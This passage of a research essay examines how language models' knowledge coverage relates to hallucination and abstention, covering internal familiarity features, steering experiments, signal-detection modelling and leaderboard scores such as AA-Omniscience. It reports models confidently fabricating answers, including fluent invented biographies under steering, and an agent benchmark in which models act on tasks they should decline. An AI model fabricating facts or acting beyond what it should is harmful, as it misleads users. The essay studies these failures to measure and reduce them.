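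Jung and Gonen also measured how often models abstained on invented and real names, across 64 combinations of model, question type and category (terms or entities). Abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare real names, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, but only 0.32 with abstention on well-known names. They therefore propose invented names as a stand-in for rare ones.

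This is reasonable for ranking models by how readily they abstain. But the rates themselves may still differ, because two sets of rates can rise and fall together while one is always higher. The 64 combinations also come from only eight models, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent observations would. And when a model answers a question about a rare real thing, it may be right, so abstention rates alone do not show how many of its answers are false.

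HalluLens suggests that ordinary-looking names do not always lead to more fabrication. GPT-4o fabricated information about the mixed scientific and medical names 66% of the time, but about businesses, events and products only 19% of the time, even though the prompt for inventing businesses asked for names that sounded familiar. A model may have learned that many small businesses leave little trace in writing, whereas a Latin species name implies that someone has described the species. Bang and colleagues combined names from several models because they found that models often recognised names they had made up themselves.

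In SyntHal, Lu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how real, fictional or nonsensical each subject looked. The link between linearity and fabrication remained after they adjusted for each rating, so strange names probably do not explain why models fabricate more for some relations than for others. But the ratings only compare invented names with each other, so they cannot show whether models treat invented names like real ones.

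Better ways of making names could reduce the problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes a method that builds names letter by letter, based on how often letters follow each other in real names of the same kind, and then removes any that match real places, drugs, diseases or English words. These names should have realistic spelling, and they do not contain the mismatched words that make some PhantomBench names look odd.

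Even when invented names are realistic, models may differ in how much they know about related real things, such as the city where an invented café is supposed to be. When Bang and colleagues grouped invented businesses and events by how often books mention their location, models fabricated most about those in moderately well-known places. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model knows enough about famous places to detect that something doesn't exist there, and so little about obscure ones that it can detect its lack of knowledge. If this is right, the effect of a model's coverage of real entities on its fabrication rate depends on how much it knows about the subject, and learning more could raise the rate before lowering it.

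## Signals of familiarity inside the model

A model can abstain selectively only if it processes names it knows differently from names it doesn't. Researchers can look for this difference directly in open models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. The activations at the last token of a name contain information about the whole name.

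The simplest way to read these signals is with a probe. A researcher records the model's activations for names it knows and names it doesn't, then fits a formula that turns each set of activations into a single score. If the score also separates names left out of the fitting, the activations contain information about familiarity. The usual measure is how often a known name scores higher than an unknown one when the researcher picks one of each at random. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

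A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. It learns these patterns, called features, without labelled names, and people can often tell what a feature responds to.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations while it runs, and check whether its answers change. They also add random patterns of the same strength for comparison, because any large disturbance can change the answers.

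### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and labelled each as known or unknown based on the model's own answers. They examined the last token of each name in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, the main unknown-entity feature responds to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

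The features are far from perfect detectors. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-entity feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. Some of the new titles may match older songs.

The features affect refusals. Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Its original answer gave Berlin as the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst, but with moderate steering it replied that it had no access to such details. Steering could also make it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing the feature's pattern from everything the model computed sharply reduced refusals.

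Strengthening the known-entity feature had a weaker effect. The model normally refused to answer a question about the invented player Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the feature was strengthened. Overall, though, refusals fell only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base models, before any chat training. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the familiarity signal, and later training connects it to abstention. If so, learning more entities could change the signal without changing how readily the model abstains.

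The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Some parts of the model copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and strengthening the feature makes these parts attend less to the name. If the feature activates on a familiar name by mistake, the model may therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored.

When a model answers instead of declining, its activations are less useful for predicting whether the answer will be right. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best feature Ferrando and colleagues found distinguished the correct answer from the wrong one in 73% of pairs.

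### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question is about something the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin does not activate these features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated them anyway, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

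This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the facts. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

The mechanism would explain why GPT-4, in the *Head-to-Tail* test, was more likely to invent answers about fairly well-known entities than about obscure ones. But the evidence for the mechanism comes from a few short prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

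### Recognising names without knowing facts or abstaining

A model can be good at recognising names and still know little about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories. Before the model began to answer, a probe could separate famous from invented names in at least 99% of pairs, even in the smallest version.

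Knowledge of facts grew much more with model size. The number of the 42 famous athletes described correctly in all five attempts rose from 0 for the smallest model to 19 for the largest, or from 6 to 33 under more lenient marking. Although the four models had a strong familiarity signal, together they declined to answer only twice in 2,520 replies about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented.

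*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a harder set of names, because famous ones are easy to recognise. The set had 1,200 real Polish entities, from popular to obscure, and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each of four families, a probe told the real name from the invented one in 86–93% of pairs. Spelling may explain part of this, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 79%.

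In models with extra Polish training, the familiarity score also rose with Wikipedia page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the other families. Two of the Polish models, both called PLLuM, are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B trained further on Polish text. After that training, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other.

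This is fairly close to a test of adding knowledge while keeping a model's size fixed, and the familiarity signal changed. But the larger PLLuM model never declined to answer in 1,600 replies, so the better signal could not have reduced its fabrication rate.

Gemma 4 12B was the only model in the study that declined to answer. Brzezinka averaged its activations for famous athletes, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and used the difference to steer it:

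| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steered towards "unfamiliar" | Steered towards "familiar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | not reported | 0% |

When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote a fluent biography for every obscure or invented athlete. Steering with random patterns of the same strength never produced a refusal and often made the text incoherent. This is good evidence that the pattern influences refusals, but it comes from one model and 42 athletes per group, and Brzezinka tested the pattern on the same athletes used to derive it.

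A different pattern, taken from a later layer, also controlled refusals. It came from comparing names the model had refused to answer questions about with names it had answered questions about, and it had little in common with the familiarity pattern. Steering against it cut refusals on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. The model's tendency to answer can therefore change while familiarity stays the same.

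Better recognition doesn't guarantee more caution. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public text. Probes separated real from invented names better in larger models, and did so in more than 90% of pairs in models above 2 billion parameters. Another language model made up the invented names, so the probes may partly have learned its naming style.

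The researchers then looked at how the models completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", using both real and invented people. A cautious model could have used a vague phrase such as "a region in his country", but the models mostly named a particular place. When the researchers directly compared the probabilities of vague and specific completions, the smallest models favoured vague ones and the larger models favoured specific ones, even for invented people. The larger models were thus better at telling real names from invented ones and more inclined to invent details. Pythia models were not trained to abstain, so this may not hold for chat models.

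Chat models also fail to use some of the information they have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten of them questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary context, rather than questions about unknown entities. The models leaned towards answering on 27% of these questions (range 11% to 41%). Parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

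### Estimating coverage without asking questions

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* introduced a probe called KEEN, which predicts how many questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model several questions about each of a few thousand entities and record its accuracy on each entity. The researchers used 3,472 entities, with about five questions each.
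2. Give the model the text "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and record the activations at the last token of the name, about three quarters of the way through the layers.
3. Fit a probe that predicts the accuracy from the activations.
4. Apply the probe to new entities.

The predictions for entities left out of the fitting correlated with measured accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Wikipedia page views correlated with it at 0.32 at most. After the initial fitting, each new entity requires only one short run of the model and no answers to grade, so it would be practical to score millions of names.

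Adding up those scores would not give a reliable estimate of coverage, though, because the probe's predictions are too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. These errors have little effect on how entities are ranked, but they greatly inflate the count of known entities in the long tail. If a model knows 0.5% of 10 million obscure entities and the probe's average prediction for them is 10%, the estimate will be 1 million known entities instead of 50,000.

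A researcher could correct this by scoring a very large random sample of entities with the probe and questioning the model about a small random subset. The model's answers reveal the probe's average error. If the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy is r, this multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − r²), compared with using the small subset alone. With r between 0.58 and 0.68, the standard error falls by 19–27%, equivalent to questioning the model about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many entities. The gain is useful but modest, and would probably be smaller in the tail, where accuracy is close to zero for nearly every entity.

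The probe can also detect facts that the model cannot produce. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on articles about one subject, its accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe scores for those subjects hardly changed. For some of those subjects, the researchers restored nearly all the lost accuracy by bypassing some later layers. A probe may therefore overestimate how many questions a model answers correctly. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models.

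### A familiarity-threshold model

A simple model shows how coverage could affect fabrication. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a description of any real system.

Suppose every name gives rise to a familiarity score, and the model answers whenever the score is above a threshold T. Scores for unknown names follow a bell curve with an average of μ and a standard deviation of 1. The fabrication rate is the share of unknown names above the threshold:

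fabrication rate = 1 − Φ(T − μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If unknown names average 0, known names average 3 and the threshold is 1, the model invents answers for 16% of unknown names and declines to answer about 2% of known ones.

The number of known entities does not appear in the formula. Greater coverage matters only if it changes the scores of unknown names or the threshold:

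| Change from the starting point | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The model knows twice as many entities, with the same spread and threshold | 16% |
| A fifth of unknown names become half-familiar, with an average score of 1.5 | 27% |
| Unknown names become easier to recognise as unknown, with an average score of −1 | 2% |
| The threshold falls to 0 | 50% |

As a model learns more names, more unknown names could seem half-familiar because they resemble ones it knows. Wide reading could instead improve the separation between known and unknown names by giving the model a better idea of what real, well-documented names are like. However, if only the average familiarity of known names changes, from 3 to 4, the fabrication rate stays at 16% unless later training raises the threshold for answering. A threshold of 2 would reduce fabrication to 2%, and the model would still decline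 questions about only 2% of known names.

For real entities, the unknown set also changes. If a model learns the missing facts about people whose names it partly recognised, those people leave the unknown set, and the conditional hallucination rate can fall.

Researchers can estimate the separation and the threshold from a model's replies, using signal-detection theory. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, the separation is

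d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two groups is

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

Here H is the share of known names the model answers about, F is the share of unknown names it answers about, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Without steering, Gemma 4 12B answered questions about roughly 76% of famous athletes and 27% of unfamiliar ones, so d′ is about 1.3 and c is close to 0. With d′ at that level, raising the threshold alone until the model invented answers for only 5% of unfamiliar athletes would also make it decline to answer about roughly 63% of famous ones.

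### Which changes the experiments support

The Bielik results fit the case where greater knowledge leaves fabrication unchanged. Larger versions knew more facts, but all of them answered almost every question. This is a weak test, because a model with almost no threshold for answering will fabricate regardless of its familiarity signal. None of these experiments taught one model about more entities while keeping its later training the same, then measured how often it abstained.

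There is some evidence, mainly from Anthropic's steering experiments and the Karpathy example, that half-familiar names lead models to invent facts. It does not show that models with wider coverage have more half-familiar names. Gemma 4 12B also does not fit the simple model, because its familiarity score barely predicted which obscure and invented athletes it would decline to answer about. It declined for 81% of the obscure athletes and 64% of the invented ones, although the obscure athletes are real and their names should be at least as familiar. With 42 athletes in each group, this gap could be due to chance. A single familiarity score is probably too simple anyway, since relational linearity also helps predict which questions lead to fabrication.

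The Pythia results support the idea that larger models separate known from unknown names better, but the improvement did not lead to more cautious answers.

The evidence is strongest for differences in the threshold. Gemma 4 12B declined to answer 52–64% of the time about real people in three professions but only 3% of the time about cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies. In Li and Shi's NameRank project, some models often replied "unknown", while others always produced a confident biography.

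Separation and threshold can also change together. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured both for AI agents given tasks, some of which they should have declined. This is only an analogy for questions about entities. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, separation (d′) rose from 1.37 to 1.78, so the newer model was better at telling the two kinds of task apart. But its threshold also shifted, with the bias towards acting rising from 0.13 to 0.47. Together, these values imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly acted on about 34% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4.

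## Comparing released models: what the scores show and what distorts them

Public leaderboards report hallucination rates for dozens of released models, and readers often cite them as evidence that models with more knowledge hallucinate more, or that they hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis's test, AA-Omniscience, suits this question better than most because it reports both accuracy and a conditional hallucination rate for each model.

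### What AA-Omniscience measures

Jackson and colleagues produced the original 6,000 questions with an automated system that uses GPT-5. The system turns facts from authoritative publications into questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, then drops the ambiguous ones. Examples include which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case, and which type of error JavaScript raises when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property. Programming questions have little to do with entities, so accuracy on the test is only a rough substitute for coverage.

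Models get no search engine or other tools. The prompt tells them to give just the answer, and to say so if they don't know it, because saying so is better than giving a wrong answer. It doesn't specify how much better, so each model has to set its own threshold for how confident it must be to answer.

The test measures accuracy, the conditional hallucination rate and a net score called the Omniscience Index, which is 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions. With A for accuracy and H for the conditional hallucination rate, this equals

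net score = 100 × (A − (1 − A) × H).

The net score ranges from −100 to 100. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025.

### The results from November 2025

Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. For four of the models, Jackson and colleagues give both accuracy and the conditional rate, from which the overall error rate follows:

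| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 was much more likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. Haiku had the least knowledge of the four models and produced the fewest false statements.

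Jackson and colleagues sort the models into four groups by accuracy and net score. Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 were more accurate and more reliable. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the ten most accurate models but guessed too often to be reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B were less accurate but more reliable. The remaining models had low accuracy but still guessed. An open Google model with 25 billion parameters is a more recent example of this last combination. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists its accuracy as 18% and its non-hallucination rate as 14%, so its conditional hallucination rate is 86%.

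Grok 4 counts as "reliable" despite a conditional hallucination rate of 64%, because its high accuracy raises its net score.

For models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues compared the scores with parameter counts. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the net score did not do so consistently. Two Nvidia models with 9 and 49 billion parameters beat others of similar or larger size. In the launch announcement, they add that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional rate was 51%.

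Because the net score already includes accuracy, a flat net score across sizes would not mean that size has no effect on guessing. If accuracy doubled from 15% to 30% between a small and a large model while the net score stayed at −30, the conditional rate would have to rise from 53% to 86%, so the larger model would be guessing much more. Jackson and colleagues describe a less regular pattern, in which larger models do not consistently have lower hallucination rates and size alone is a poor guide.

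### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the test. In its description of its methods, it says this version has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower as a result, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from a net score of 43 on the old version, reported in September, to 46 on the new one, so even small comparisons across versions are unreliable.

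The table combines scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" come from solving the net-score formula for the missing value. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three by net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Net score | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Overall error rate |
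|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 48 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 46 | at most 48% | 4% | 2–4% |

Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a conditional rate of 59% at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

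In this table, the models that know more also guess more. The gaps are too large to be chance, since each conditional rate is based on over a thousand questions and random variation is only one or two percentage points. But three of the four models were chosen for having the highest net scores, and that selection can create the pattern by itself. Among models with a net score of exactly 50, one with 55% accuracy must have a conditional rate of 11%, one with 65% accuracy a rate of 43%, and one with 75% accuracy a rate of 100%. A model that was both less accurate and more inclined to guess would have a lower net score and drop out of the comparison.

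The pattern doesn't hold further from the top, where small models can have very high or very low rates. Gemma 4 26B A4B has less than a third of Carbon's accuracy and about eight times its conditional rate. On the old version of the test, the lowest rate in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and can't store many obscure facts.

Comparing successive models from one company is more informative, because they probably have more in common. Gemini 3 Pro led the accuracy ranking in November 2025 with a conditional rate of 88%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 points, to about 50%, in the next version. Accuracy fell only from 56% to 55%, while the net score rose from 16 to 33.

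OpenAI made a similar change. At maximum effort, the conditional rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The extra knowledge might have contributed to the drop, but Google's rate fell nearly as much without any gain in accuracy.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions by Wei and colleagues, provides an even clearer case. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its small reasoning models:

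| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, o4-mini places slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly three times as many false statements. For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than GPT-5-mini but got only two more right. If the two models have the same factual knowledge, about 4% of those extra guesses were right.

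The contrast shows that the conditional rate can differ greatly even when measured knowledge is almost the same, but not whether a large difference in knowledge would also change the rate.

### When each model faces different unknown questions

In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion (oshrimpton, 2026), the commenter solid_fuel quoted a blog post which argued that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model to always have an answer. As evidence, the post cited AA-Omniscience rates including 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Another commenter suggested instead that if Opus misses only the hardest questions, its remaining errors may be the hardest for any model to recognise.

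This could affect any comparison of conditional rates, since each model has its own unknown set. Suppose a test has 500 questions about half-familiar entities and 500 about obscure ones. When a model doesn't know the answer, it guesses wrongly on 80% of the half-familiar questions and 20% of the obscure ones, and otherwise abstains. Now compare the model before and after it learns more facts, with no change in this behaviour:

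| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Half-familiar questions known | 100 | 450 |
| Obscure questions known | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong on half-familiar questions | 80% of 400 = 320 | 80% of 50 = 40 |
| Wrong on obscure questions | 20% of 500 = 100 | 20% of 400 = 80 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 420/900 = 47% | 120/450 = 27% |

The rate falls by 20 points because the model has learned the answers to most of the questions it used to guess at. It is still exactly as likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a given kind of question.

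The same learning can also raise the model's rate. If the model guesses wrongly on 20% of unknown half-familiar questions and 80% of unknown obscure ones, its rate rises from 480/900 (53%) to 330/450 (73%). Both directions are plausible for real models, since GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B showed opposite trends in the *Head-to-Tail* test.

One can correct for this by comparing models only on questions that all of them miss. In the first example, 50 half-familiar and 400 obscure questions are unknown both before and after, and the rate on these is 27% both times. One can also calculate a rate for each popularity group and give the groups fixed weights. With equal weights, the rate is 50% before and after. Published AA-Omniscience rates are not adjusted in either way, so two models with very different accuracy could differ by 20 points even if they treat any given unknown question the same way. An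 80-point gap between models with similar accuracy is harder to explain by differences in which questions they miss.

### Willingness to answer affects both scores

Developers can train a model to answer more or less readily, and this changes both its accuracy and its conditional rate. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 400. Its developer then trains it to abstain less often, without teaching it any new facts, and it answers 100 of those 400 questions and gets 40 right. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, and its conditional rate rises from 20% to 35%.

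For this reason, Argon's lower accuracy doesn't prove that it knows less than Carbon. Some of its abstentions may conceal correct answers.

Scoring rules may also create a link between knowledge and caution. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its overall Intelligence Index, where AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the conditional rate a weight of 5%. Take a question on which a model would otherwise abstain, and let p be its chance of guessing correctly. On a test with N questions, a guess raises accuracy by p/N on average. It also raises the conditional rate by about

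(1 − p + pH) / (N(1 − A)),

because wrong guesses add to the wrong answers and right ones shrink the unknown set. Since accuracy counts twice as much, guessing improves the Index only if

p > 1 / (2(1 − A) + 1 − H).

For a model with a conditional rate of 50%, this threshold is 48% if its accuracy is 20% and 83% if its accuracy is 65%. The more a model knows, the smaller its unknown set, and the more each wrong guess lowers its score. A developer who tuned models for this Index would therefore make the better-informed ones more cautious, even if knowing more did not help them detect gaps in their knowledge. It is unknown whether any developer does this, but the scoring rule could produce a correlation that looks like an effect of coverage.

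### Reasoning, sampling and substitute models

Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. The differences between the highest settings are small. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up, and Fable 5.1's accuracy on the newer version was 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. Switching reasoning on or off can matter much more, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A fair comparison would need equivalent settings for every model, but each company defines its own levels. For example, the late 2026 table compares Anthropic's "max" with Google's "high".

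Artificial Analysis normally runs models without reasoning at a temperature of 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends something else. The extra randomness from the higher temperature could make reasoning models slightly more likely to produce a wrong answer that isn't their most probable one, as it did in the small models that Hron and colleagues trained.

Some entries may combine answers from two models. Several Claude scores are labeled "fallback", and one lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. This suggests that a second model answers some questions, for example when the main model's safety filters block them. If so, the score mixes the knowledge and caution of both models.

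### Lucky guesses and the choice of questions

AA-Omniscience asks for exact names, dates and numbers, so most guesses fail, but some questions have few plausible answers. Arkansas has only 75 counties, for instance. If a model guesses on a share q of the questions it doesn't know, and a share g of those guesses is right, its measured conditional rate is

q(1 − g) / (1 − qg).

With q at 50%, the measured hallucination rate is 47% if one guess in ten is correct and 43% if one in four is. Correct guesses also raise accuracy, so a test with many guessable questions makes models that guess often appear to know more and hallucinate less than they actually do.

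The questions may favour some models. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. If they dropped questions that those models could answer, the set will over-represent gaps in those models' knowledge. They also acknowledge that GPT-5 helped write the questions, which might favour related models, and that many sources come from English-speaking countries.

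Results vary by subject too. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A different mix of subjects, or of popular and obscure entities, would have changed the ranking.

### Training dates, published questions and search

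No model, however large, can know about events after its training data ends. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that this makes the ability to recognise missing knowledge valuable in its own right. Differences in training cutoff also distort comparisons, because later models may know facts that earlier ones could not have seen. The effect was small in the original AA-Omniscience set, where fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025. It would be larger for older models, and for strong models, which have fewer unknown questions. If a model misses 1,000 questions and 100 of them concern events after its training, those 100 are a tenth of the questions used to calculate its conditional rate.

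Training on the test questions could also inflate a model's scores. Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private, so comparing scores on the two sets can help detect this. Across 86 models in October 2026, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. There is thus little sign that training on the published questions has inflated scores.

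Many people use models that can search the web, and for them a closed-book rate is a poor guide to how often they will meet a false statement. Published hallucination rates for the same model can also differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% and cut the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis had Astra at 51% on AA-Omniscience that month, but its rate counts only hard questions that Astra did not answer correctly. Astra's rate is lower than Sol's in all three sets of figures, but Sol's rate is 1.8 times Astra's on AA-Omniscience, 2.9 times in OpenAI's first version and 4.7 times in its revision.

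### Mistakes in marking

AA-Omniscience has had at least three automatic judges. Jackson and colleagues began with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human markers better than the alternatives they tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the judges of two other tests at the same time. Most models moved by less than a point on the overall Intelligence Index, but their hallucination rates could have moved more, since under the current weights a 10-point change in a model's conditional rate would move the Index by only half a point.

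Even a careful judge has to interpret ambiguous instructions. Under the original marking guide, "100.2 million" is correct when the expected answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the expected answer is 28 million. How the judge marks such close answers affects both accuracy and the conditional rate.

Errors in the answer key distort the scores more, mainly for strong models. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of 1,000 questions, and two models answer only the questions they know. One knows 200 answers, and the faulty key marks 4 of them wrong. With 800 abstentions, its conditional rate is 4/804, or 0.5%. The other knows 900 and has 18 marked wrong, so its rate is 18/118, or 15%. Neither model made anything up, but as accuracy rises, faulty questions become a larger share of the questions not marked correct, so errors in the key can make a well-informed model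 look unreliable.

At the accuracy levels of late 2026, the effect is smaller but still matters for the lowest rates. If 2% of the answer key were wrong, a model that knew 48% of the answers and never guessed would have a measured hallucination rate of nearly 2%, about half of Argon's 4%. The true share of errors in the AA-Omniscience key could be higher or lower than 2%.

### A cleaner study

Earlier experiments contain most of the parts of a better comparison. Bang and colleagues tested the same models on real and invented entities, Jung and Gonen compared different sizes within a family, and Lu and colleagues compared a model before and after instruction training. Kalai and colleagues varied the stated penalty for errors. Combining these parts in one study would make it possible to separate what a model knows from how readily it answers:

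1. **Measure coverage with abstention ruled out.** Draw real entities at random from several popularity groups, ask every model the same questions repeatedly, and require an answer each time. Cautious models then can't hide what they know. Correct the results for lucky guesses.
2. **Give every model the same unknown questions.** Use real questions that all the models fail when they have to answer, along with invented names. Check the answer key for the real ones by hand, since faulty questions will collect in this group.
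3. **Match the invented names for familiarity.** They should resemble real, obscure names in spelling and in how common their parts are. In open models, researchers can also compare the internal familiarity scores of real and invented names, because a name that looks odd to one model may look ordinary to another.
4. **State the penalty for a wrong answer and vary it.** Ask the known and unknown questions again with abstention allowed, at penalties of, for example, 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.
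5. **Compare related models.** Use several sizes from the same family, and versions from before and after post-training.

Varying the penalty gives a curve for each model instead of a single point. At every penalty, researchers would record the share of known questions a model declines and the share of unknown ones it answers. They could then compare fabrication rates between models that decline the same share of known questions. Suppose two models each decline 5% of the questions they can answer. Under signal-detection assumptions, if known and unknown names are two standard deviations apart in one model (d′ = 2), it will invent answers to 36% of the unknown questions. With a separation of three, the figure is 9%. If larger coverage improved separation, the better-informed models would have lower curves, whereas if it changed only their willingness to answer, they would be at a different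 point on the same curve.

The number of models will probably limit such a study more than the number of questions. In the *HalluLens* results, the correlation between accuracy and fabrication was about −0.06, but with only 13 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.59 to 0.51, so there could be a substantial effect in either direction. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.2 would take around 100 models, and more if many came from the same few companies, because related models do not provide independent evidence.

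An experiment could answer the causal question with far fewer models than a comparison of released ones. Researchers would continue pretraining two copies of one base model, one on text about roughly a million entities it doesn't know and the other on the same amount of text about entities it already knows. Both copies would then go through identical post-training and be tested on the same invented names. Repeating this with different numbers of new entities would show whether the fabrication rate rises, falls or stays level as the model learns more entities.

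Even identical post-training can still distort the comparison. If the examples include facts that only the more knowledgeable copy has learned, they train the other copy to give answers it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues and Becker and colleagues found that such training can increase wrong answers, so the less knowledgeable copy might guess more for that reason alone. The examples should therefore include answers only about entities that both copies know, and abstentions only about entities that neither knows.
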